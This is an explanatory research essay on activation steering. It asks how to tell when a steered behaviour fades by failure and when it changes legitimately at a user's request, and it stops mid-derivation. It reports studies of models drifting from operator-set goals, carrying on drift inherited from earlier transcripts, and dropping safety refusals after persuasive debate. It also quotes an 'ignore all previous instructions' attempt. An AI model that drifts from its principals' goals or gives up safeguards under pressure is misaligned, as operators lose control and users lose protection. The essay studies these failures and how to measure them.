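# Separating Steering Decay from Legitimate Context-Driven Behaviour Change in Language Models

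## Activation steering and the problem of reading a decline

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without altering its weights or prompt. An engineer picks a property of the output, such as politeness or readiness to refuse a request, finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with it, and adds a multiple of that direction to the activations as the model produces text.

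Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) pointed out in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* that much of the early evidence for activation steering came from very short outputs. People mostly use models in conversation, though, and over a long conversation the steered property often fades. Sometimes this is because the steering has stopped working, and sometimes it is because the model is responding appropriately to a user who may have changed their mind, corrected a fact, proposed a game or asked it to drop the steered tone.

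### How a transformer carries a conversation

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token. Each of a series of layers then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading part of the stream and adding back its negative. A steering vector is also added to the stream, so later layers could remove it in the same way.

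Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a shorter vector. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √D) · V

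Here q is the query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, D is the length of a key, and softmax turns raw scores into weights. The result goes into the newest token's residual stream.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change once computed, so the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. Everything earlier in a conversation influences the next word through this cache.

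The cache can carry behaviour as well as a record of the preceding words. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained small models to answer every request in German, then had the original model generate from the modified model's cache. It largely answered in German too. When the modified model generated from the original model's cache, it mostly stopped answering in German. Skills such as extracting records from text generally did not transfer this way. A formal tone seems more like answering in German than like extracting records, so a steered tone may depend partly on the cache from earlier turns and only partly on the steering applied at the current word.

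### Building a steering vector and applying it

The commonest recipe takes a difference of means. Collect examples that show the concept and examples that do not, run both sets through the model, and record the residual stream h at one chosen layer and token position. Then

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it).

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this general form. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, Contrastive Activation Addition. It used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. The subtraction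 cancels whatever the two prompts share. For a formal tone, one could pair formal letters with casual rewrites.

Other features cancel only if the two sets of examples match on them. If the formal letters are also longer, or all about business, then v partly encodes length or business too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by drawing about 90 per cent of its examples from one cluster of topics. A vector built from means alone then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, where 1 means the two point the same way.

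The edit itself is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away from it. Values of α can't be compared directly between papers that scale the push differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps v at the length the subtraction produced, while Xenos and colleagues rescale the push to a fraction of each token's own activation.

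Researchers also disagree about where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at all token positions after the user's prompt. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) steer formality with a vector built by a different method and add it at every generated token. *Steering Awareness* adds it only at the last token of the prompt. Scalena and colleagues, who edited attention outputs instead of the residual stream, compared steering only the first generated token with steering at constant strength and steering that faded out over the reply. The effect of steering only the first token usually did not last. For example, a model steered this way towards Italian and asked about deserts began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but lost the steering within the sentence and continued in English: "Due to the arid climate".

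In a conversation, the choice of which tokens to steer also affects later turns. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) describes how an edit at one layer spreads to all later layers and to future tokens, and how repeated edits can compound until they spoil the text. If the engineer steers only the tokens the model generates, its replies enter the cache with the push in them and the user's messages enter without it. By turn 12, the next token depends on both the push applied at that point and the traces of pushes in earlier replies.

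A fixed α does not guarantee a fixed result either, because adding a vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour the context already produces (*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, 2024). In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that the effect varied a great deal between samples and was often the opposite of what they wanted, even though the average effect was in the right direction. A drop in formality in one conversation is therefore weak evidence of either steering decay or legitimate context-driven change.

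### Curves, probes and transcripts

Researchers usually plot steered behaviour over a conversation by turn, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. Each point on the curve is the average score of the replies at that turn across many conversations. For formality, the score can come from another model. Kialy and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate each text from 0 (highly informal) to 1 (highly formal), and its ratings correlated moderately with human ones (0.62). Other studies use a stricter measure. Xenos and colleagues, who followed steered conversations for 20 turns, counted only replies that were both on-concept and fluent.

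A probe looks at the inside of the model instead. It is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, here whether the text is formal. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where an experimenter fits W and b on labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations and leaves open whether the model depends on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same point and describes an established check: remove the direction that the probe found and see whether performance changes. Steering adds a trap of its own. A probe at the layer where the engineer adds v will very likely detect formality, because the engineer has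 just put it there.

Who wrote the conversation also matters. Text is on-policy when the tested model generated it itself, in the condition under test. *DIAL* (2026), a method for setting how strictly a model follows an instruction, trains its steering component on such text because a steered model's replies can differ from those of a model that only has the instruction in its prompt. In replay, the experimenter instead gives the model a fixed transcript as though it had taken part. Bigelow and colleagues replayed up to 128 exchanges, each a yes-or-no question about a persona with the answer already filled in.

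Replay gives the steered and unsteered models the same conversation history, so any difference between their next replies comes from the steering. However, the steered model might never have written that history. The experimenter also has to decide whether to apply the vector while the model processes the old turns, because without it the cache will lack the effects of steering that a real steered conversation would leave. On-policy conversations, in which each model continues from its own replies, are what users encounter, but after ten turns the steered and unsteered conversations have different histories. They also create a feedback loop, since Scalena and colleagues note that words which already show the steered property become more influential as generation continues. Ten formal replies in the history can therefore lead the model to write another, even without further steering.

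### The formal model and the pirate

Suppose a model is steered towards a formal tone by adding a vector of constant strength at every generated token. In conversation A, the user asks ordinary questions throughout, about a train journey, a recipe and a tax form. In conversation B, the user does the same for seven turns, then at turn 8 asks the model to speak as a pirate from then on. In both conversations, the formality score starts at about 0.9 and falls to about 0.4 by turn 12.

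The raw curve does not show what caused the decline. A sudden drop at turn 8 is some evidence that the pirate request caused it, but averaging many conversations with requests at different turns spreads the drop into a slope that looks much like A's. Even a clean drop at turn 8 does not show that the steering was still fully effective at turn 7, because the same request at turn 2 might have produced a more courtly pirate.

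The steering may have weakened, so that adding the same vector now changes the output less than it did. Attention has more tokens to spread its weights over, so the traces of any one steered reply may have less influence. But according to Bigelow and colleagues, steering and context each shift how strongly the model favours a concept, and the two shifts add up. Opposing context can therefore build up until it outweighs a constant steering effect. The unsteered model's tone may also change. Scalena and colleagues found that their model wrote formally by default, so some of the initial 0.9 may not have come from the vector, and some of the later fall may be the model's ordinary tone relaxing in a long chat. Separating these explanations requires comparing the steered model with the same model, unsteered, in the same context.

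The text may also have broken down. When Scalena and colleagues steered their model towards formality at the strongest constant setting, it produced "Upon having having having having" and so on, and their classifier still labelled the output formal. A different judge could well have rated it less formal. A formality score can therefore hide a collapse or make one look like a change of tone, so experimenters need a separate check on fluency. Repetition counts are the natural choice, but they rise gradually as a conversation grows even without steering, which is why *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports unsteered figures beside the steered ones.

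Another possible cause is resistance, meaning that some of the model's computation works against the edit, though the term doesn't imply intention. Later layers might cancel part of the added vector, or the model might begin a reply in the steered manner and then correct itself. The resulting drop in formality would look the same in the output as one caused by a weakened steering signal, although the remedy might differ.

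Another possible explanation is that the vector now has a different effect. An engineer who computed v from single letters has measured a direction at one kind of position in one kind of text. By turn 12 the residual stream is in a different state, and adding v may change the length or caution of the replies more than their tone. A vector that picked up business topics along with formality is a likely candidate for this problem.

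Finally, the model may be doing what the user asked. That is the natural first guess in B, and if it is correct, the drop to 0.4 is a success.

### What hangs on the answer

Some people want to use steering as a safeguard. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses it to restore honesty and compassion in a model whose system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells it to behave badly, then tests whether the repair lasts over five or ten turns. If the steering fades, so does the protection, and the user may not notice. An operator who wrongly attributes the decline to the model following the conversation will leave the protection unrepaired. Mistaking a context-driven change for decay can also do harm, because operators tend to respond to a decline by raising α. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text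 worse, and if the text was already breaking down, stronger steering will probably ruin it.

In personalisation, errors are more annoying than dangerous. *DIAL* describes hypothetical cases in which a user chooses how strongly a writing style should apply, parents set the level of a child-safety instruction, and a company does the same for its product policy. If a user chooses a formal tone and later asks the model to talk like a pirate, the model should drop the formal tone. Raising the setting's strength to restore it would override the user the setting is meant to serve. The parental control is different because the parent chose the setting but the child is talking to the model, so a child's request for a scarier story should not lower the safety level.

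## When a steered model should change its behaviour

A change in a steered model's behaviour is legitimate when the target behaviour, meaning what the model ought to do, has also changed. To judge whether it has, an experimenter needs to know what the steering is for and who may override it, as in the examples of the child's scarier story and the user's pirate. The size of the drop and the wording of the request are not enough on their own.

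### Role-play, instructions and facts

The commonest legitimate causes of change are requested role-play, a new or withdrawn instruction, and an updated fact.

The formal model that starts talking like a pirate at turn 8 is an easy case of role-play. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, uses nearly the same example (OpenAI, 2025). A request to speak like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing, even if the user never mentioned swearing. A harder case is a user who asks the model to play a retired chemist teaching an apprentice to make a nerve agent, because the recipe would work just as well outside the story. Under the Spec, higher-ranking rules apply to the model in the same way when a user draws it into a different persona. The best reply may well keep the chemist's voice and leave out the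 chemistry. A single score for "still steered" can't record that one part of the behaviour should change while another stays the same.

An instruction like "you can drop the formal tone now" is simple to follow, but a request is harder to interpret when the user doesn't say how long the change should last. Suppose the user asks a formal model for one breezy birthday message to a colleague, then goes back to a tax form. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade-press account of the latest Spec, reports that a model should not store a request from one particular context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If the same reasoning applies within a conversation, the model should return to the formal tone for the tax form. But if the user's next message is "and one for her husband", the breezy tone should stay. The 2025 version advised models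 to assume that earlier context still matters when they can't tell a follow-up from a change of subject. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance both when a legitimate change begins and when it ends.

When a user corrects a fact they are in a good position to know, such as that the train leaves at 9:40 and not 9:10, the model should replan. But the user's authority over what the model does doesn't make their claims true. If the user writes that Lyon has just become the capital of France, the model could reasonably accept this as the premise of a quiz and still decline to repeat it in a school essay.

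### Which steering a user may override

These judgements require a ranking of who has authority over which parts of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, asks for models that use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

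In the 2025 version, that chain has five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules from OpenAI come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which are weak defaults. A later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, and the model's own earlier replies have no authority. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas hints in the context can override a guideline.

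A steering vector is not part of any message, so it has no level until the engineer assigns one based on its purpose. The table applies the ranking to four uses of steering.

| What the steering is for | Closest level | The user asks for a pirate | The user writes in slang but asks for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal house style, as a weak default | Guideline | Drop the formality | May relax |
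| A formal tone that the user chose | User | Drop the formality | Stay formal |
| A tutoring company's policy of giving hints, not answers | Developer | Change the voice, keep to hints | Keep to hints |
| Refusing to explain how to make weapons | Root | Change the voice, keep refusing | Keep refusing |

The steering in the first two rows is overridable, while the steering in the last two is non-overridable, at least by the user. A steered safeguard is meant partly to resist the user, so if the user talks the model out of it, the steering has failed. The tutoring row adapts an OpenAI example in which a ninth-grade pupil tells a maths tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints.

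In a long conversation, ten turns of slang could be a reason to relax a weak default, but not a setting that the user chose. KIberblick reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or higher. The same gradual slide towards informality is therefore context tracking if formality was only a weak default, but a failure if the user chose it. The model's own replies carry no authority, so informal replies earlier in the conversation don't justify another one.

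This is one company's ranking, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow it. An experimenter can use it to set target behaviours, but not to predict what a model will do. Another ranking would work as well, provided the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results.

### Whether the labels are subjective

When people judge whether a behaviour change is legitimate after reading the replies, their labels may simply reflect which changes they like. They might call a drop in formality context tracking if the result is charming, but decay if it is embarrassing. To avoid this, several raters should label each context as "hold" or "yield" beforehand. They should see the conversation up to the tested reply and the stated purpose of the steering, but not the reply itself or the steering strength.

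Raters will still disagree sometimes, and the experimenter should report how often. Raw agreement flatters the labels if most contexts are easy, so a common measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 contexts, each chooses "hold" for 80 of them, and they agree on 90. Chance would give agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. The ten disputed contexts should stay in the data as a separate group. Readers ought to know if a conclusion about steering depends on which rater is right about those ten.

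Agreement can be high when the changes are explicit. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built conversations in which a user revises a task, and an audit recovered the intended final request for 95 per cent of the test set. Other conversations will be less clear. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers and give little guidance on difficult decisions. A set of contexts made only of such examples would give a high kappa but would be a poor test of how a model handles difficult cases.

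The remaining objection is that somebody has to choose whose wishes count. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the system prompt tells a model to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while other messages push it to treat the sickest first. The paper's measure counts treating the sickest first as drift, which it is relative to the operator's instruction. Many raters would call it the better behaviour, and no statistic will settle whether it is. Raters can still agree on what the operator asked for, which is enough to measure whether the model kept to it.

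### Two ways to be wrong

Once the labels exist, a steered model can fail by yielding when the steering should hold, or by holding when it should yield. The two error rates have different denominators:

wrongful yielding = share of "hold" contexts in which the model drops the steered behaviour

wrongful holding = share of "yield" contexts in which the model keeps it

A plain persistence score does not distinguish steering decay from legitimate behaviour change. Suppose two models are steered towards a formal tone and tested on 100 conversations, half of which contain a legitimate request to drop it. Model 1 drops the tone in exactly those 50. Model 2 stays formal in 25 conversations of each half, so it wrongly keeps the tone in 25 conversations and wrongly drops it in another 25. Both models score 50 per cent on persistence, although the first made no errors and the second made 50. Raising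 the steering strength will probably make a model wrongly drop the tone less often but wrongly keep it more often. Both changes raise the persistence score, so an engineer who tracks only that score will see the second as an improvement too.

### Steering against an explicit request

The clearest evidence that steering can persist when it should give way comes from code. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steered models between five pairs of alternatives, including Python and C++, and the machine learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. For each pair, they built a difference-of-means vector from prompts for the two alternatives and added it at every token in one layer. They tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and used another model to judge which language or library appeared in the output.

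When the prompt expressed no preference, the unsteered models mostly chose the more common option, and the vectors moved them strongly towards either option. Rahman and colleagues also gave the models prompts that explicitly requested the opposite of what the vector promoted. The vector often overrode the request, most reliably for common targets such as Python, TensorFlow and NumPy, and less consistently for rarer ones such as Boost and CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed the strongest and most lopsided overrides, while those in Llama3.1-8B were more moderate.

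Rahman and colleagues treat these overrides as evidence of control, which they are for a company that must keep its code in one language, but they are errors for a user who asked for C++ and received Python. The way the team chose the layer may have encouraged the overrides, because they picked whichever layer produced the most outputs of the desired kind, with no penalty for ignoring a later request. Stronger steering also had a drawback. In one pair, raising the multiplier from 1 to 4.5 increased control until the code became repetitive or incomplete.

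Each test was a single prompt that included the conflicting request from the start. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the user asked for C++ at turn 8, after seven turns of steered Python. The Python in the history might make the request even harder to follow.

Steering a model to obey whoever has the higher rank would be convenient, but a first attempt did not do this reliably. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B favour the system prompt over the user. The model tended to obey instructions that appeared to have majority support, so Zeng used as a steering vector its mean activation on majority-minority conflicts minus its mean activation on system-user conflicts. In one test, the system prompt asked for fewer than 5 words and the user for more than 30; in another, these demands were swapped. Stronger steering shortened the reply in both tests, which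 favoured the system prompt in the first and the user in the second.

Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. But a vector that only shortens text would produce the same pattern, and in the first test a random vector also shortened replies at high strength. Under either explanation, the vector did not restore the ranking. If Zeng is right, a safeguard of this kind could also make a model more obedient to an attacker.

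### Users who change their minds

Models also keep following outdated requests without any steering. Zhang and colleagues measured this with IntentFlux, a benchmark that turns tasks with a known correct answer into conversations. It splits each task into small goals, which a simulated user adds, deletes or replaces one at a time. Some replaced goals are plausible alternatives, such as a different programming language. Others are decoys, which the user introduces and later withdraws. The benchmark keeps a decoy only if following it would change the grader's verdict. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating the task.

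Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, attempted 125 such tasks covering code, maths, databases, summaries and tool use. They earned full credit on 58 to 64 per cent of tasks when given the final request directly in one message, but on 18 to 26 per cent in the hardest conversations. Individual models dropped by 34 to 45 percentage points.

Part of that drop could be due to the length of the conversation, so Zhang and colleagues ran a turn-matched control. The user stated the final task in the first turn, then sent neutral confirmations that nothing had changed, until the conversation had as many turns as the one with revisions. The mean score, which also counts partial credit, was 0.778 for the single message, 0.734 for the control and 0.469 for the conversation with revisions. Length therefore lowered the score by about 0.04, and something about the revised conversation lowered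 it by another 0.27.

The control rules out length as the main cause, but it does not isolate the effect of stale requests. It presents the whole task in one place, whereas in the revised conversation the model has to collect the task from many messages and discard the outdated parts. Having to collect the task may account for some of the 0.27. Zhang and colleagues say that the control does not separate the effects of wording, kind of revision, or decoys and replaced values.

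They also tried using a tracker to list the currently active requirements before the model answered, which raised the mean score on medium-difficulty conversations from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model the correct final list raised the score to 0.549, still far below the single-message score. So even with a correct statement of what the user now wanted, the model did worse when the old conversation remained in its context. Compressing the history helped little or not at all, since a summary can preserve an old request next to its replacement.

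When a steered model fails to change its behaviour as it should, the steering vector isn't always the reason. If a model steered towards formality stays formal after the user has asked it to stop, the earlier instructions and replies may be responsible. To find out, the experimenter needs to see how the unsteered model responds to the same request.

### Facts that change and beliefs that move

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and the claims in its prompt. They asked three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, for a country's capital, then asked again with a contradicting statement before the question. The largest model kept its original answer 99 per cent of the time. It adopted the statement in about 77 per cent of cases when asked about Olympic gold medallists, which it presumably knew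 less well. The smallest model always adopted the statement on the medallist questions.

The wording of the statement had much less effect on the largest model. Writing that a city "has just become" the capital raised its acceptance of the claim from 0.5 to only 2.4 per cent, and attributing the news to the country's president lowered it to zero. The claim was false, so keeping the stored answer was right, but this model would almost always have given the old capital even if the country really had moved it. The familiarity of the fact seems to have influenced the model's answers more than the plausibility of the update.

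Code gave a cleaner test of whether models wrongly hold to stored knowledge. Some prompts asked the model to work in an imaginary language that was like Python except that a certain function no longer existed. Because the language was imaginary, the claim needed no checking. When code prompts conflicted with stored knowledge, the models still relied on that knowledge most of the time.

Bae and colleagues then tried to steer models towards either stored knowledge or the prompt. They took the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without a conflict, kept the part along a probe's direction, and added or subtracted the result. They measured the share of answers that switched to the desired side, excluding those already there. On one set of coding problems, steering towards stored knowledge succeeded in 26 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and steering towards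 the prompt in 11 to 17 per cent. For Olympic winners, the pattern was reversed in the largest model, with 4 per cent towards stored knowledge and 24 per cent towards the prompt.

Some of these figures rest on very few answers. The largest model's 20 per cent success in steering capitals back to stored knowledge represents about one answer out of five, judging by the reported averages, because the model rarely gave answers from any other source. Still, the overall pattern suggests that steering works better towards whichever source the model already favours. Steering also has a limit that a larger sample would not remove. A vector that makes a model trust its prompt will do so whether a correction is true or false, so something outside the model has to label which it is.

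A model's beliefs can also change without anyone supplying a new fact. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked unsteered models a question, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7 per cent of cases when another model used information to persuade it. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2 per cent of political questions after reading political texts with no persuader involved. Stated positions changed early in a conversation, while the models' choices when using tools kept changing as it grew longer.

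Whether those shifts are errors depends on the question. The debate figures combine moral dilemmas with safety queries that one model had at first refused and another had complied with. A model that changes its mind about a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument may be doing what a thoughtful person would do, but it has failed if it starts answering a dangerous request because its opponent was eloquent. A single shift rate of 54.7 per cent doesn't separate these two cases, and a study of steering that reported only average change would have the same problem.

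### Pressure that should not move a model

Menon and colleagues fixed the target in advance, which makes their results easier to interpret. In their main simulation, a model manages a stock portfolio, and its system prompt tells it to maximise profit. Messages from stakeholders, along with news and market data, press it to buy low-emission stocks instead. The simulation makes the two aims incompatible. At each step they computed

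drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget,

which is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it opposes the goal.

Under direct pressure for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the other models continue for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer variant where the model first had to minimise emissions and then switch to profit, only GPT-5.1 always recovered within ten steps. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but kept their old environmental ones, so they acted on both the current goal and the outdated one.

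The old transcript gave the models no legitimate reason to change, since nobody with authority had revised the goal. In steering studies that replay fixed transcripts, a history of replies in which steering was absent or had faded could by itself pull a steered model away from its target, and the decline would look like the effect of a weak vector. But Menon and colleagues used no steering vectors, so we don't yet know how well a vector would withstand such a history.

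They also tested the opposite case, in which a model pursued profit for 15 steps before they rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. This time the model should have changed its behaviour. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs when it could reason before acting. Qwen3-235B therefore made both errors, abandoning a goal that still applied and keeping one that no longer did. In both cases it continued the pattern in the transcript, so being too stubborn or too pliable doesn't explain its behaviour.

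A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over the user's message also did not predict whether it would resist drift. When the two stated opposite goals, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often, despite its trouble with inherited drift. Clearer wording helped some models. GPT-5-mini kept fully to the goal only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve it. Under the vaguer prompt, part of the measured drift may have been uncertainty about the goal.

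## Measuring the steering effect when context moves the baseline

Once raters have labelled a context "hold" or "yield", the experimenter knows what a steered model should do in it. To find out whether the vector still works, the experimenter also has to measure the vector's effect separately from the conversation's.

### From the raw score to the steering effect

The obvious thing to measure is the raw steered score, such as the formality of a steered model's replies at turn 12. Call it S(C), where C is the context. The baseline, B(C), is the score that the same model gets without steering, in the same context and on the same question. The steering effect is the difference between them:

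E(C) = S(C) − B(C)

The change in effect between an early and a late point in a conversation is E(long) − E(short). Substituting the definition shows what goes into a curve of raw scores:

S(long) − S(short) = [B(long) − B(short)] + [E(long) − E(short)]

The first bracket is the change in the baseline, and the second is the change in the steering effect. A raw curve shows only their sum, so very different combinations of the two could produce the formal model's fall from 0.9 to 0.4. The table uses invented numbers.

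| What happened | Baseline, early → late | Steering effect, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| The vector stopped working | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0 |
| The model's ordinary tone relaxed | 0.6 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Some of each | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.1 |

A flat curve can also hide a shrinking steering effect. Suppose the steered model's formality score stays at 0.9 while the user's messages grow more formal and the baseline climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. Steering looks durable from the raw score, but by the end the unsteered model is just as formal.

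Both runs need the same context, so the experimenter has to replay a fixed transcript.

Researchers broadly agree on this comparison but express it in different units. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, subtract the unsteered probability of a token from the steered one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same comparison in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted the behaviour against the strength, and fitted a straight line. The baseline is the line's height at zero strength. A context that moves only the baseline raises or lowers the whole line, while a weaker steering effect flattens it.

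### Why the scale matters

Probabilities, unlike log-odds, are bounded at 0 and 1, so a push of a given size changes them less near those limits. Subtracting the baseline is therefore not enough to measure the steering effect when the score is a probability.

On a question with two possible answers, the log-odds are easy to obtain. Softmax makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so

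log(p_yes / p_no) = logit_yes − logit_no

Tan and colleagues used this difference because it is likely to follow the model's activations in a straighter line than the probability does.

Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of a formal reply and the baseline starts at 0. Then either the user makes a request that lowers the log-odds by 4, or the user makes no request and the steering effect falls to 0.5.

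| Situation | Steered log-odds | Baseline log-odds | Steered probability | Baseline probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 38 points |
| After a request worth −4 | −2 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| After the push falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 12 points |

An experimenter who reports only the gap in probability would conclude that steering has lost about seventy per cent of its effect in both cases. But after the request, the push is still 2 in log-odds. A small change in log-odds moves a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that change, which is 25 percentage points per unit at 0.50 but only about 2 at 0.02. The gap shrinks because the request has moved the model to a flat part of the curve, where the same push changes the probability less. Raising the steering strength might be reasonable when the push has fallen to 0.5, but not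 after a legitimate request.

Economists have a closely related problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The method assumes that without treatment both groups would have followed parallel trends. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that this assumption holds under every order-preserving change of scale only if, essentially, treatment is as good as random for part of the population and untreated outcomes have a stable distribution over time for the rest.

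Steering experiments have an advantage because the experimenter can run the same model on the same transcript with the vector on and off, and so can observe what the unsteered model does. But whether the effect at turn 12 equals the effect at turn 1 still depends on the scale used to measure it, as the example shows.

Some results are the same on any scale that preserves order, such as probability or log-odds. The effect has shrunk if the baseline stays fixed while the steered score moves towards it, and it is zero if the two scores become equal. This is a good reason to test long contexts that keep the baseline fixed, as neutral filler is meant to do.

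These guarantees apply to a single conversation and can fail for averages. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every conversation, and every baseline starts at 0. Later, half the conversations have drifted to a baseline of −4 and half to +4. The average baseline probability is still 0.50, but the average steered probability has fallen from 0.88 to 0.56. Converting those averages to log-odds gives an apparent effect of 0.23, although steering still adds 2 in every conversation. Baselines probably spread out in this way in long conversations, so experimenters should compute the effect within each context before averaging.

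Log-odds are also very sensitive to small errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. If 2 replies out of 100 are formal instead of 1, the estimate rises by 0.7, and if none are formal, it is minus infinity. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model avoids this problem, but no single token gives the probability of a formal tone. A judge's formality rating of 0.4 is not the same as a 40 per cent chance of a formal reply either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and had a judge model mark whether the concept was present in each reply. The share of replies marked "present" can be used as a probability.

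The person using the system cares about the probability. Suppose a safeguard vector adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing a dangerous request, and an attacker's message subtracts 4. The vector's effect is unchanged, but the model now refuses only 12 per cent of the time. Measured in log-odds, this is wrongful yielding without steering decay. The safeguard has still failed, and its designer would need to use a stronger vector from the start or reduce the effect of the attacker's message.

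### Steering as a prior, context as evidence

The worked example simply assumed that the request and the vector add up. Bigelow and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, at least on the log-odds scale. They consider a concept c, for instance that the model is speaking as a certain persona, and its opposite c′. The model's "belief" in c is the probability that its answers imply for c, which needn't involve anything like a human belief. By Bayes' rule, after a context x,

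p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which describe how strongly the model favours the persona before it has read anything. The second is the strength of the evidence in the context. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the standard sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the resulting log-odds into a probability. (Bigelow and colleagues write an extra minus sign inside the sigmoid at one stage, but their final formula for the log-odds is the one below.)

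The context in their experiments consists of N answered questions, all answered as the persona would. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies of long prompts, however, had found that a model's prediction error on the nth example falls roughly as a power of n. Adding up those errors gives

A·1^−α + A·2^−α + … + A·N^−α ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1 − α)

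Each further example therefore adds less evidence than the one before. In this formula, the exponent α sets how quickly the evidence added by each example declines, and m is the steering strength.

For the steering term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the concept along a straight direction in its activations. If so, a linear readout of the residual stream h gives the log-odds as w·h + k, where w and k are fixed. Adding m times a steering vector d changes this to

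w·(h + m·d) + k = (w·h + k) + m(w·d)

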